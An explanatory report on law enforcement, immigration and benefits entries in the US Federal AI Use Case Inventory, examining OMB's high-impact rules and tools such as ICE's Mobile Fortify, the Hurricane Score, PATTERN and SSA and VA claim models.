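# Law enforcement, immigration and benefits uses in the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory

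## What is the inventory, and how does it mark a use as consequential?

The US Federal AI Use Case Inventory is a public list of how federal civilian agencies use or plan to use artificial intelligence (AI). An agency fills in one entry for each use case, which is a single application such as matching a traveler's face to a passport photograph. The entry gives the AI's purpose, what it produces, how far along it is and whether it involves personal information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, writes the questions and combines the agencies' answers into one file.

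Much of that file concerns research, paperwork and IT, but some entries concern whom officers investigate or detain, whom the government lets into the country, and who receives a benefit or is suspected of fraud. These entries come mainly from the Departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Justice (DOJ) and Veterans Affairs (VA) and from the Social Security Administration (SSA).

### Where the duty comes from

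President Trump created the inventory requirement in Executive Order 13960 of December 3, 2020, and Congress put it into statute in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. OMB issues instructions for each year's inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their entries and until January 28, 2026 to post a public version. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the public deadline had been December 2, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed it. Agencies may revise their lists at any time, and DHS did so in mid-2026. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for a 2026 inventory, so the 2025 rules are the newest.

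The inventory's questions change a good deal between rounds. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counted 10 fields in the 2023 file, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Since 2024, though, OMB has required every agency to mark any use consequential enough to need extra safeguards.

### Two labels become one

The first version of that marking came from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden administration memo M-24-10. It had two labels, and a use could carry both. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, and that decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities in areas such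 as housing, credit and employment; or access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

OMB replaced that memo on April 3, 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and merged the two labels into one, "high-impact". AI is now high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with "a legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The formal definition lists the effects that count, including those on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, on access to critical government services, and on health and safety.

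Whether a use counts as high-impact depends heavily on the term "principal basis", which M-25-21 does not define. The output has to be *a* principal basis for the decision, so there can be others. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) paraphrases the test as "the principal basis", which is stricter than the text supports. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area and still not meet the definition, because its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. For example, a triage model picks the cases that staff look at first. Staff make every final decision, but the model still influences who gets looked at. The agency must judge whether that makes the model's output a principal basis, and analysts dispute how agencies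 have made this judgment.

### The presumed categories

Both memos list purposes that OMB presumes to be consequential, so that agencies have a starting point for judging each use. Four areas on those lists concern liberty, immigration status and income.

| Area | Presumed rights-impacting, 2024 | Presumed high-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Risk assessments of individuals; identifying suspects; forecasting crime and its victims; license plate readers; monitoring of social media and prisons; location tracking; bail, sentencing and parole | Risk assessments of individuals; identifying suspects; forecasting crime; tracking private vehicles; social media monitoring; digital forensics; location tracking; bail, sentencing and parole |
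| Biometrics | Face, iris, fingerprint or gait matching by law enforcement; one-to-many identification in public places | The same |
| Immigration | Decisions or risk assessments on immigration, asylum or detention status; risk assessments of people planning to travel to the US or already there; border access through biometrics or online monitoring; location monitoring; migration forecasts | Risk assessments related to foreign nationals seeking temporary or permanent access to the US, including for immigration, asylum, detention or travel approval |
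| Benefits | Access to, eligibility for or loss of critical services; fraud detection; penalties; biometric checks for logging in | Applications for critical services and benefits; continued eligibility; fraud detection; penalties; biometric checks for logging in |

"One-to-many" identification means comparing one face or fingerprint with a whole gallery of people to find out who someone is. (The one-to-one kind checks whether a person matches a single claimed identity.)

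The policing, biometrics and benefits categories changed little under the new administration, but the immigration category narrowed. In 2024 it expressly covered people who had already entered the country and the monitoring of their location for detention. The 2025 wording centers on people "seeking" access, so a tool for finding someone who has lived in the US for years fits it less clearly. Such a tool might still fall under the policing category, which includes location tracking.

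OMB also changed when the presumption applies. Under its 2024 memo, the presumption applied if an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The 2025 list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action. Read literally, this is nearly circular, because an agency must find that the AI meets the central part of the high-impact definition before it has to presume that the AI is high-impact. Agencies have not read it quite so literally, because under that reading they would have had no reason to report uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

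That last label means the agency has decided that a use in a listed category does not meet the definition, and this decision has become easier to make. In 2024 only the agency's chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for AI governance, could make it. The officer needed a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under OMB's 2025 memo, "an appropriate agency official" makes the decision and notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB can see the paperwork on request. The chief AI officer can still overrule the official and declare the use high-impact, and the agency must still publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

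### What the high-impact label requires

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices under OMB's current memo:

- test the AI before deployment and prepare a plan for mitigating its risks;
- complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with a review by someone in the agency who took no part in development and a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
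- monitor the AI in use for adverse effects;
- train operators to interpret its output and act on it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

These closely resemble the 2024 practices. In the law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences. (Friedler worked on the Biden memo while at the White House.) They name the lower priority given to bias and equity as one of the two biggest changes, and the text of the memos supports this.

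OMB's 2025 memo, M-25-21, dropped the explicit duty to test for differences between demographic groups. Under the 2024 memo, an agency with a rights-impacting use had to assess whether the model performed significantly worse for some groups than for others in real-world conditions. It also had to consider whether other data could act as a proxy for a characteristic such as race or age, and to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. The 2025 requirements are narrower. The impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected classes and any planned mitigation of harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and monitoring must look for effects that may violate civil rights law. An agency may well decide that it needs error rates for each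 group to do this, but OMB no longer tells it to produce them.

Agencies also no longer have to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, or let them opt out in favor of a human alternative where practicable. The opt-out never applied to AI used solely for fraud detection or criminal investigation, so its loss affects benefit claimants more than suspects.

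A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular use. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. OMB requires a public summary of each waiver. If the use itself is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

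Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB did not specify how many months or people count as "limited".

For everything else the deadline was April 3, 2026, a year after the memo. An agency that could not document the minimum practices for a high-impact use by then had to stop using the AI. The 2024 memo also required agencies to comply or stop, with a deadline of December 1, 2024 and possible extensions of up to a year. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the April date, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label.

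The label also determines how much an entry discloses. OMB requires agencies to answer its nine risk-management questions only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed, so an agency need not answer them for a pilot or for a use it has determined not to be high-impact. Eight of the questions are multiple choice or tick-box, and agencies answer only the one about potential impacts in their own words. An agency can therefore report that it completed an impact assessment without publishing any of it.

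### How many uses there are

The 2025 file holds 3,611 entries, of which agencies marked 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The VA accounts for 215 of the 445, or 48%, just short of the majority that FedScoop attributed to it. Agencies labeled another 110 entries as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Brookings counted 170 entries at DOJ and 86 at DHS that support law enforcement, and 17 at SSA that support service delivery and benefits processing.

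Reports of the growth since 2024 disagree because they use two different totals for that year. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies when it was first published in mid-December 2024. By January 23, 2025, OMB had added four late agencies and the total was 2,133. Government Executive reported growth of 105% using the first total, while FedScoop and Brookings used the second and reported about 70%.

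The second version is the better base for comparison, especially for law enforcement, because DOJ was one of the four late agencies. DOJ added 240 uses and marked 124 of them as rights- or safety-impacting. Those 124 account for the whole rise in marked uses between the two versions, from 227 to 351. From the second version to the 2025 inventory, the number of marked uses grew from 351 to 445, while their share of the inventory fell from about 16% to 12%.

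Even the 70% increase overstates how much the use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the governmentwide increase. It told FedScoop that the cause was fuller reporting of research projects. The inventory also includes projects not yet in use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a stated stage were pilots or at an earlier stage.

### What the inventory leaves out

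The Defense Department and the intelligence community do not list their uses, and other agencies omit AI that forms part of a national security system. OMB exempts most basic and applied research, but not research AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. According to Brookings, the inventory also does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

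Agencies may also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public where disclosure would conflict with law or government policy. OMB points agencies to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect some law enforcement records, among other things. If only certain details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest of the entry. It may not withhold a use to hide a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders cannot check whether an agency has followed these rules. The 2024 memo required yearly totals for unlisted uses, including how many affected rights or safety, but M-25-21 has no equivalent requirement.

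The DHS inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal inventory that DHS had left out of its public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). For comparison, DHS's public list for 2024 had 183 entries in total.

The entries that do appear have often been incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Some lacked required items such as the stage of development, and two listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. A separate GAO review found that DHS did not verify whether the uses it listed were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. Brookings found that over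 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information on risk mitigation, partly because the VA left many answers blank.

DHS seems to have become better at completing the inventory's required fields. In 2024, GAO assessed the department's 2023 inventory and concluded that gaps remained. EconoTimes reported that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the file DHS had posted in January. EconoTimes does not name the GAO document, so the finding rests on its account, in which GAO checked whether the information was present but did not establish whether any of the systems produce accurate results.

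## What do the entries show about facial recognition and risk scoring in policing and immigration?

DHS listed 238 AI uses for 2025 and classed 86 of them as law enforcement, more than for any other purpose. It marked 35 of those 86 as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Two immigration agencies account for 78 of the 86. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders and ports of entry, has 49, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has 29. ICE's entries for all purposes nearly doubled in a year to 51.

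DOJ's inventory has 315 entries. About 62% of the deployed ones are for law enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50, and 27 of the 50 support law enforcement. The FBI marked nine of those 27 as high-impact, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. DOJ acknowledged withholding some information, so the true numbers may be higher.

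DOJ has disclosed little about safeguards for these tools. Das and colleagues found that DOJ listed operator training as still in progress in every entry where it had to answer that question. According to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, the FBI seems to be adopting high-impact uses faster than it documents safeguards for them.

At least one DOJ entry restricts what officers may do with a face match. The US Marshals Service uses Clearview AI, a search engine for faces built on billions of images scraped from the internet. DOJ wrote that a match is only an "investigative lead" and that officers must corroborate it before they act, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Officers who follow that rule have time to discover that a match is wrong, whereas an ICE officer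 using the Mobile Fortify app gets the result while the person is still standing there.

### Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to find out who someone is during an encounter. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked ICE emails. It later obtained DHS's privacy threshold analysis, the form on which DHS decides whether a system needs a full privacy review. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) summarizes that form. Together with DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry for ICE, it gives the path of a scan:

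1. The officer points the phone at a person's face. The app can also photograph identity documents and capture fingerprints without contact.
2. The app sends the image to CBP, which runs it through its Traveler Verification Service.
3. If no match comes back, the officer can take fingerprints, which CBP checks against IDENT, the government's largest biometric repository.
4. CBP's systems return possible matches with biographic details, and the app displays them.

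ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, uses matching software from the Japanese company NEC. The software converts a face into a template, a mathematical description that a computer can compare with templates of stored images, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* explains. The government databases the app draws on hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). After a match, an agent may see immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, and information about family members, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide from the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law.

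ICE describes the app's purpose as "confirming individuals' identities", but it describes the output as a set of possible matches. A search of a large gallery finds faces that resemble the one in the photograph, and the right person may not be among them. WIRED made this objection in February 2026, when it reported that the app cannot verify who people are. By then ICE had used the app in the field about 100,000 times.

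DHS lists the app twice, once for ICE and once for CBP. Both entries are labeled high-impact, and both agencies began using the app in May 2025 (ICE on May 20). CBP owns and operates the matching models and uses NEC as its vendor, while ICE has no contract with NEC and only receives the results. ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" and referred readers to CBP's entry for details.

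It makes sense for a model's owner to test it, but ICE uses the results in conditions that CBP's border systems do not normally face. An airport camera photographs a traveler who is standing still and looking at it, and CBP can often narrow the search to the passengers on a flight. A street scan has neither advantage, so good results at an airport gate would not show that the app works well on the street. ICE's entry gives no error rate for either setting. It lists "None" for demographic variables, but that question concerns the data the AI uses, so the answer does not show whether the app makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

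In the January 2026 inventory, ICE reported that almost everything OMB requires of a high-impact use was unfinished for the app. Eight months after deployment, pre-deployment testing was still "in-progress", as were the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring protocols, fail-safe and appeal process. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts and planned to do so during the impact assessment. Under "operator training", it gave an answer about monitoring protocols, apparently by mistake. None of this broke OMB's rules at the time, because agencies had until April 3 to comply.

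Whether ICE met the April 3 deadline is unclear. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that DHS had generally filled in the risk sections for high-impact uses by the time it posted its next version in July. The article does not discuss Mobile Fortify, which was not among the four uses that DHS retired. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, asked what had happened between April and July with uses that previously lacked this information. If ICE completed the safeguards after April 3, it should have stopped using Mobile Fortify until they were in place.

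#### Objections and replies

Critics object that officers can use the app on many people whom ICE could not deport. The privacy threshold analysis permits officers to collect information from people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and ICE does not let anyone decline. DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even when a photograph matches nothing in its records, so it also keeps those of US citizens whom officers scan by mistake.

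Federal law requires privacy impact assessments, which analyze how a government system handles personal information. According to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and allied groups, ICE never completed one specifically for Mobile Fortify. The threshold analysis concluded that the app required an assessment, but ICE and CBP privacy officers replied in the same form that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". One of the documents they relied on covers the Enforcement Integrated Database, which holds enforcement records. This is a weak answer, since an assessment of how ICE stores records need not address whether officers should scan strangers in public.

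Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of color. The AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* page lists a report that the app misidentified a woman twice during an enforcement operation in Oregon. It also lists the case of a person observing ICE in Minneapolis whom a Border Patrol agent allegedly claimed to have identified by facial recognition. Three days later, the observer reportedly lost membership of Global Entry, a program for faster border crossings. These two reports don't show how often the app fails. When 404 Media asked about ICE's use of facial recognition in October 2025, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", but three months later it confirmed the app and its vendor in the inventory.

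Illinois and Chicago sued on January 12, 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, the 2025 immigration enforcement campaign in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among the policies it calls unlawful, along with roving patrols and warrantless arrests. US District Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit on November 30, 2026, because the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had sued after many agents had left Illinois, so any claim of future misconduct was speculative, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report that Miller (2026) quotes in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

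Ellis did not rule on whether the scanning is lawful, and the plaintiffs may refile by February 1, 2027. She urged them to narrow their claims to policies that directly concern them and that agents are actively enforcing when they refile. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) adds that an earlier appeals court decision had made her doubt that they could get an injunction. A claim about face scanning might have a better chance of surviving than one about the 2025 patrols if agents still scan people in Illinois, but neither account reports that Ellis singled out face scanning.

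DHS has been extending face scanning to local police. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched a separate app, Mobile Identify, for officers whose departments have 287(g) agreements, under which local police enforce immigration law. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go, which leaves the officer less room for judgment than a list of possible matches would.

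In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by scanning a person's face. Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some already had access. DHS launched the tool in September 2025 and calls it the ICE Task Force Module. According to Biometric Update, it is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. It is unclear how ICE would train local officers or whether someone could challenge a wrong match.

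### The Hurricane Score

Through its Alternatives to Detention program, ICE uses check-ins and monitoring technology to supervise some people with pending immigration cases instead of detaining them. From February 2019 it used a model called the Hurricane Score to estimate which of them were most likely to abscond, meaning to stop complying and disappear. The score ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk.

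ICE built the model itself. DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry describes it as a quasi-binomial classification model, which is closely related to logistic regression. This type of model weights each input and combines the results to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. ICE trained the model on the records of people no longer in the program, so the score reflected how closely someone's case resembled those of people who had absconded.

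The entry describes the inputs only as case management details and the participant's actions, plus sex and age. Fortune (2024) reported that Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, gave more detail in a letter to Just Futures Law. He listed the number of violations, the time spent in the program and whether the person had a travel document. The number of violations depends partly on how closely ICE is watching. Someone under stricter supervision has more chances to commit a recorded violation, which could raise the next score and lead to stricter supervision again. The entry does not discuss this possibility.

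During periodic reviews of each participant's case, an officer or analyst entered the person's details, received a score and could consider it when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision or change the monitoring technology. Critics think the score had wider effects. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* calls it a "detention scoring program" and criticizes DHS for keeping it at the end of 2024, when the department shut down an asylum text-analysis tool and another that predicted approvals of an immigration application. The Independent quotes DHS's position that the score "does not make decisions on detention". Even if that is true, the score could still have considerable influence on the officers who do decide.

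DHS acknowledged that an inaccurate score from the model "might lead to stricter or more lenient compliance or technology requirements" if officers relied on it as a primary factor. Its stated safeguard was that officers used the score as one factor among many. DHS did not publish how often the score was wrong or how often officers departed from it, so outsiders cannot tell how well this safeguard worked.

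The inventory lists far more complete safeguards for the Hurricane Score than for Mobile Fortify. ICE reported completed testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and operator training, and DHS's chief AI officer had carried out the independent review. But ICE marked the fail-safe as not applicable, and individuals could not appeal. ICE explained the lack of an appeal with a standard answer citing "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance", without stating which of the three applied. A person could face stricter monitoring partly because of a wrong score and have no way to contest it.

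DHS listed the score as retired in July 2026, after more than seven years of use. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment on the update. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies AI, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether ICE found a flaw, replaced the model or stopped needing it.

### PATTERN

The federal prison system's risk score affects liberty more directly, and researchers have studied it much more. The First Step Act of December 2018 required DOJ to develop a way to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Consultants for the National Institute of Justice, DOJ's research agency, built the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), which the Bureau of Prisons uses.

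PATTERN gives points for factors such as current age, type of offense, education and disciplinary incidents in prison. The total places each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022) explains that prisoners can earn time credits toward early release under the Act by working and taking classes, but only those at minimum or low risk are eligible for it. A few points can therefore determine whether someone leaves prison early. The Bureau reassesses people periodically, so good behavior and completed programs can lower a score, but the type of offense stays fixed.

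#### Accuracy and racial differences

DOJ must review and validate the tool every year. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* (2022) concluded that version 1.3 predicts recidivism accurately. The institute's fourth annual review found that the general recidivism tools, which predict any return to crime, overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people.

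Both findings can be true. A score can rank people well, with those who reoffend usually scoring higher than those who do not, and still be too high for a whole group. If the tool overstated Black prisoners' risk, they would reoffend less often than White prisoners with the same score, and some would miss early release as a result.

Earlier reviews had also found racial differences, and in April 2022 DOJ moved the boundaries between risk levels on the general tool, according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*. DOJ did not change its assessment of violent recidivism, which it called an essential check for public safety. Moving a boundary can make more people eligible, including many whose risk the tool had overestimated, but it does not change anyone's score, so the gap between groups with the same score remains.

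Much of the validation evidence comes from the same few people. The consultants Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque prepared the fourth review for DOJ, and both worked with Gwinn on a later journal study, *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). Their willingness to report racial differences counts in their favor, but more independent work and better records would help. In *Federal Prisons*, GAO auditors examined the Bureau's risk and needs assessments and made six recommendations, several of them about improving data collection. The Bureau agreed with all six.

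Some critics reject this kind of prediction altogether. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that AI readily finds variables that correlate with the ones its designers left out. Removing race from the inputs would therefore not guarantee equal treatment. The objection is serious, but without a score, prison staff would still have to estimate risk, and their judgments would be harder for researchers to check.

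#### One tool, two labels

PATTERN, a recidivism risk score, appears twice in DOJ's 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs, which includes the National Institute of Justice, labeled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. Das and colleagues note that DOJ had marked both entries as rights-impacting in 2024, and they report no reason for the different labels in 2025.

The labels look reversed. The Bureau holds the prisoners and applies the score to them, while the Office of Justice Programs mainly funds and publishes research on it. OMB presumes that risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement are high-impact. The PATTERN score determines who meets the eligibility rule, so it seems to be a principal basis for the decision, even though the Bureau could argue that Congress set the rule and PATTERN only supplies a number.

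The other entry, for PATTERN, also has problems. According to FedScoop, the Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN as agentic AI, meaning a system that plans and carries out tasks with some independence, and gave July 2025 as the start of its use. But PATTERN is a points-based score that DOJ was already evaluating by 2022. The office may have been describing a new system built around the score, or it may have filled in the form incorrectly.

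The Bureau's choice of label also exempted it from OMB's risk-management questions.

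## What do the entries show about benefits decisions and fraud detection?

Medical tools make up much of the VA's high-impact list. In 2024, the vast majority of its rights- and safety-impacting uses belonged to its health system, and many of its AI tools were diagnostic devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) found that only 28 of the department's 367 entries for 2025 concern "government benefits processing", and that most of the 28 were not yet in use. At most 28 of the VA's 215 high-impact entries, then, concern benefits processing.

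Those few entries concern a large benefits program. GAO's chief scientist told Congress that the VA paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025 (Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*). SSA's list is also short, but its models affect how long disabled people wait for benefits and which decisions get reviewed.

### Social Security's disability models

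SSA's disability models estimate likelihoods from past cases, and staff use the estimates to choose which files to open first. The models are more modest than the term "super intelligence", which SSA now uses for its AI on its public page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

The Quick Disability Determinations model scores new applications to identify claims where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. SSA moves those claims ahead of the rest. It built the model on data from the forms of millions of earlier applicants, according to its inventory (SSA, 2024).

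The other two models are used after an examiner has made a decision. Both estimate which decisions are most likely to be wrong, so that quality reviewers can check them. Pre-Effectuation Review covers approvals before they take effect, so an error can delay a sound approval. Targeted Denial Review covers denials, where an error can leave a wrong denial in place.

#### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for disability benefits, and 100 of them have claims strong and well documented enough for an examiner to approve in 20 days. The Quick Disability Determinations model scores every claim from 0 to 100, and SSA sends those that score 90 or more to a fast queue. That queue receives 70 of the strong claims and 10 weaker ones. The other 30 strong claims go to the ordinary queue, where a decision takes 200 days.

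One of those 30 claimants scores 86 because she described her illness vaguely on the form. An examiner approves her claim after 200 days, 180 days later than claims that were no stronger. Back payments may eventually cover the missed benefits, but she has to pay half a year's rent without them. Nobody decided she should wait, and she has no denial to appeal.

SSA could lower the threshold to 80. Suppose this adds 20 of the 30 missed claims and 60 weaker ones to the fast queue. The queue would double to 160 claims, and claims in it would wait longer unless SSA added examiners.

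Now suppose the examiner wrongly denies her claim. Examiners deny 600 claims from the ordinary queue, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers have time to recheck 60. If they chose at random, they would expect to find 4 of the wrong denials. Targeted Denial Review picks the 60 with the highest estimated chance of error, and these include 24 of the wrong denials, six times as many. She could still be among the 16 people whose wrong denials nobody rechecks, and would then have to appeal. SSA put the wait at the hearing level at 265 days, the shortest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

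A person makes every decision in this example, but the models still affect who gets paid and when. Das and colleagues make the same point about triage tools across the inventory, and find that agencies labeled almost half of them high-impact. OMB's definition of high-impact covers significant effects on *access* to critical services, and a delay of several months seems to qualify, though an agency could argue that a place in a queue is not a decision about benefits.

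#### Models that look for people to pay less

SSA's 2024 list also includes models that flag current beneficiaries or suspicious claims.

| Model | What it flags for staff | Mistake that could hurt someone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing disability review | People whose health has probably improved | Someone still disabled has to prove it again |
| Supplemental Security Income redetermination | Cases with the largest expected overpayments | Someone paid correctly faces a financial review |
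| Anomalous iClaim | High-risk online claims | An honest claim waits for an extra check |
| Representative payee misuse | People who may be misusing a beneficiary's money | The misuse continues because the model misses it |
| PATH | Appeals likely to succeed at a hearing | A strong appeal gets no priority |

(PATH works in the claimant's favor, and might catch someone whom the earlier models missed.)

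The list gives no error rate for any of these models. SSA could estimate some error rates from its reviewers' corrections. If reviewers look only at flagged cases, SSA can estimate how often flags are wrong, but it would also have to check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many errors the model missed.

### Veterans' disability claims

The VA uses AI mostly to collect and arrange evidence for its claims processors. Its Automated Decision Support tool retrieves information for a claim, and the VA states in its entry that the tool "is not intended to replace trained claims processors".

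A second tool helps draft memos on veterans' toxic exposure by filling in parts from their records. The PACT Act, a 2022 law, extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and toxic chemicals, and each memo can take 30 to 60 minutes to complete by hand. The VA told Nextgov/FCW that the tool "does not make any decisions about the claims", yet labeled it high-impact. That fits OMB's rule that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use. If a memo omits a veteran's posting near a burn pit, a processor who trusts it may well deny a valid claim.

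The VA reports that the memo tool is 98.12% accurate, has helped with more than 181,000 forms and has saved about 54,581 hours, according to Military Times. That is about 18 minutes per form. The accuracy figure could refer to whole memos or to single answers. If it refers to whole memos, about 3,400 of them contained a mistake. Neither GAO nor the VA's inspector general appears to have published a test of the tool.

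The VA wants Automated Decision Support to cover more conditions. In its AI strategy, it also expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication", which is much closer to deciding a claim than fetching records is. One tool in development, AICES, would index the evidence on a veteran's diagnosis, its severity and its connection to military service. The VA expects it to reduce in-person medical exams by making more use of existing records. Fewer exams would spare many veterans a trip, but if the tool overlooked a record, there might be no exam to reveal how ill the veteran was.

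The main argument for these AI tools is speed, and delays do hurt veterans. The VA cut its backlog of disability claims by 61% in a year, but its press secretary credited workload management and overtime, so the reduction is weak evidence that the AI tools speed up claims.

Veterans can appeal a claims decision whether or not AI contributed to it. But OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a denial, so a veteran may not know to question a pre-filled memo. Thomas warned that generative AI could make appeals even more complicated, because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an output.

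In an April 2026 review, the inspector general examined a related kind of automation, automated decisions on benefits for survivors of veterans who died of service-connected causes. Almost all of the decisions and notification letters had legal or procedural problems. Thomas does not link that system to an AI entry, and a procedural problem does not mean that the VA paid the wrong amount. But the required notifications were particularly weak, and survivors need proper notice to understand and contest a decision.

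### Fraud detection

#### Redirected payments at the VA

Thieves sometimes change the bank account on a veteran's file so that the next payment goes to them. The VA estimates that one or two of every 1,000 direct-deposit changes are fraudulent. Its Payment Redirect Fraud model flags suspicious changes for investigators, who review them and correct any that are fraudulent.

Because this fraud is rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose, again with invented rates, that veterans make 100,000 changes and 150 of them are fraudulent. A model that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest changes would flag 135 fraudulent changes and about 1,000 honest ones, so nearly nine out of ten flags would be wrong. A model that never flagged anything would be right about 99.85% of the changes, so a high accuracy figure would not show that a model can detect fraud.

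The VA seems to have had this problem. The contractor Booz Allen wrote that it built a machine learning model to help the Veterans Benefits Administration filter false positives out of its payment-redirect investigations (*Using AI to Protect Veterans from Fraud*). It did not give the model's error rates, but it wrote that a separate tool for finding payments claimed on behalf of dead veterans had "close to 100% accuracy".

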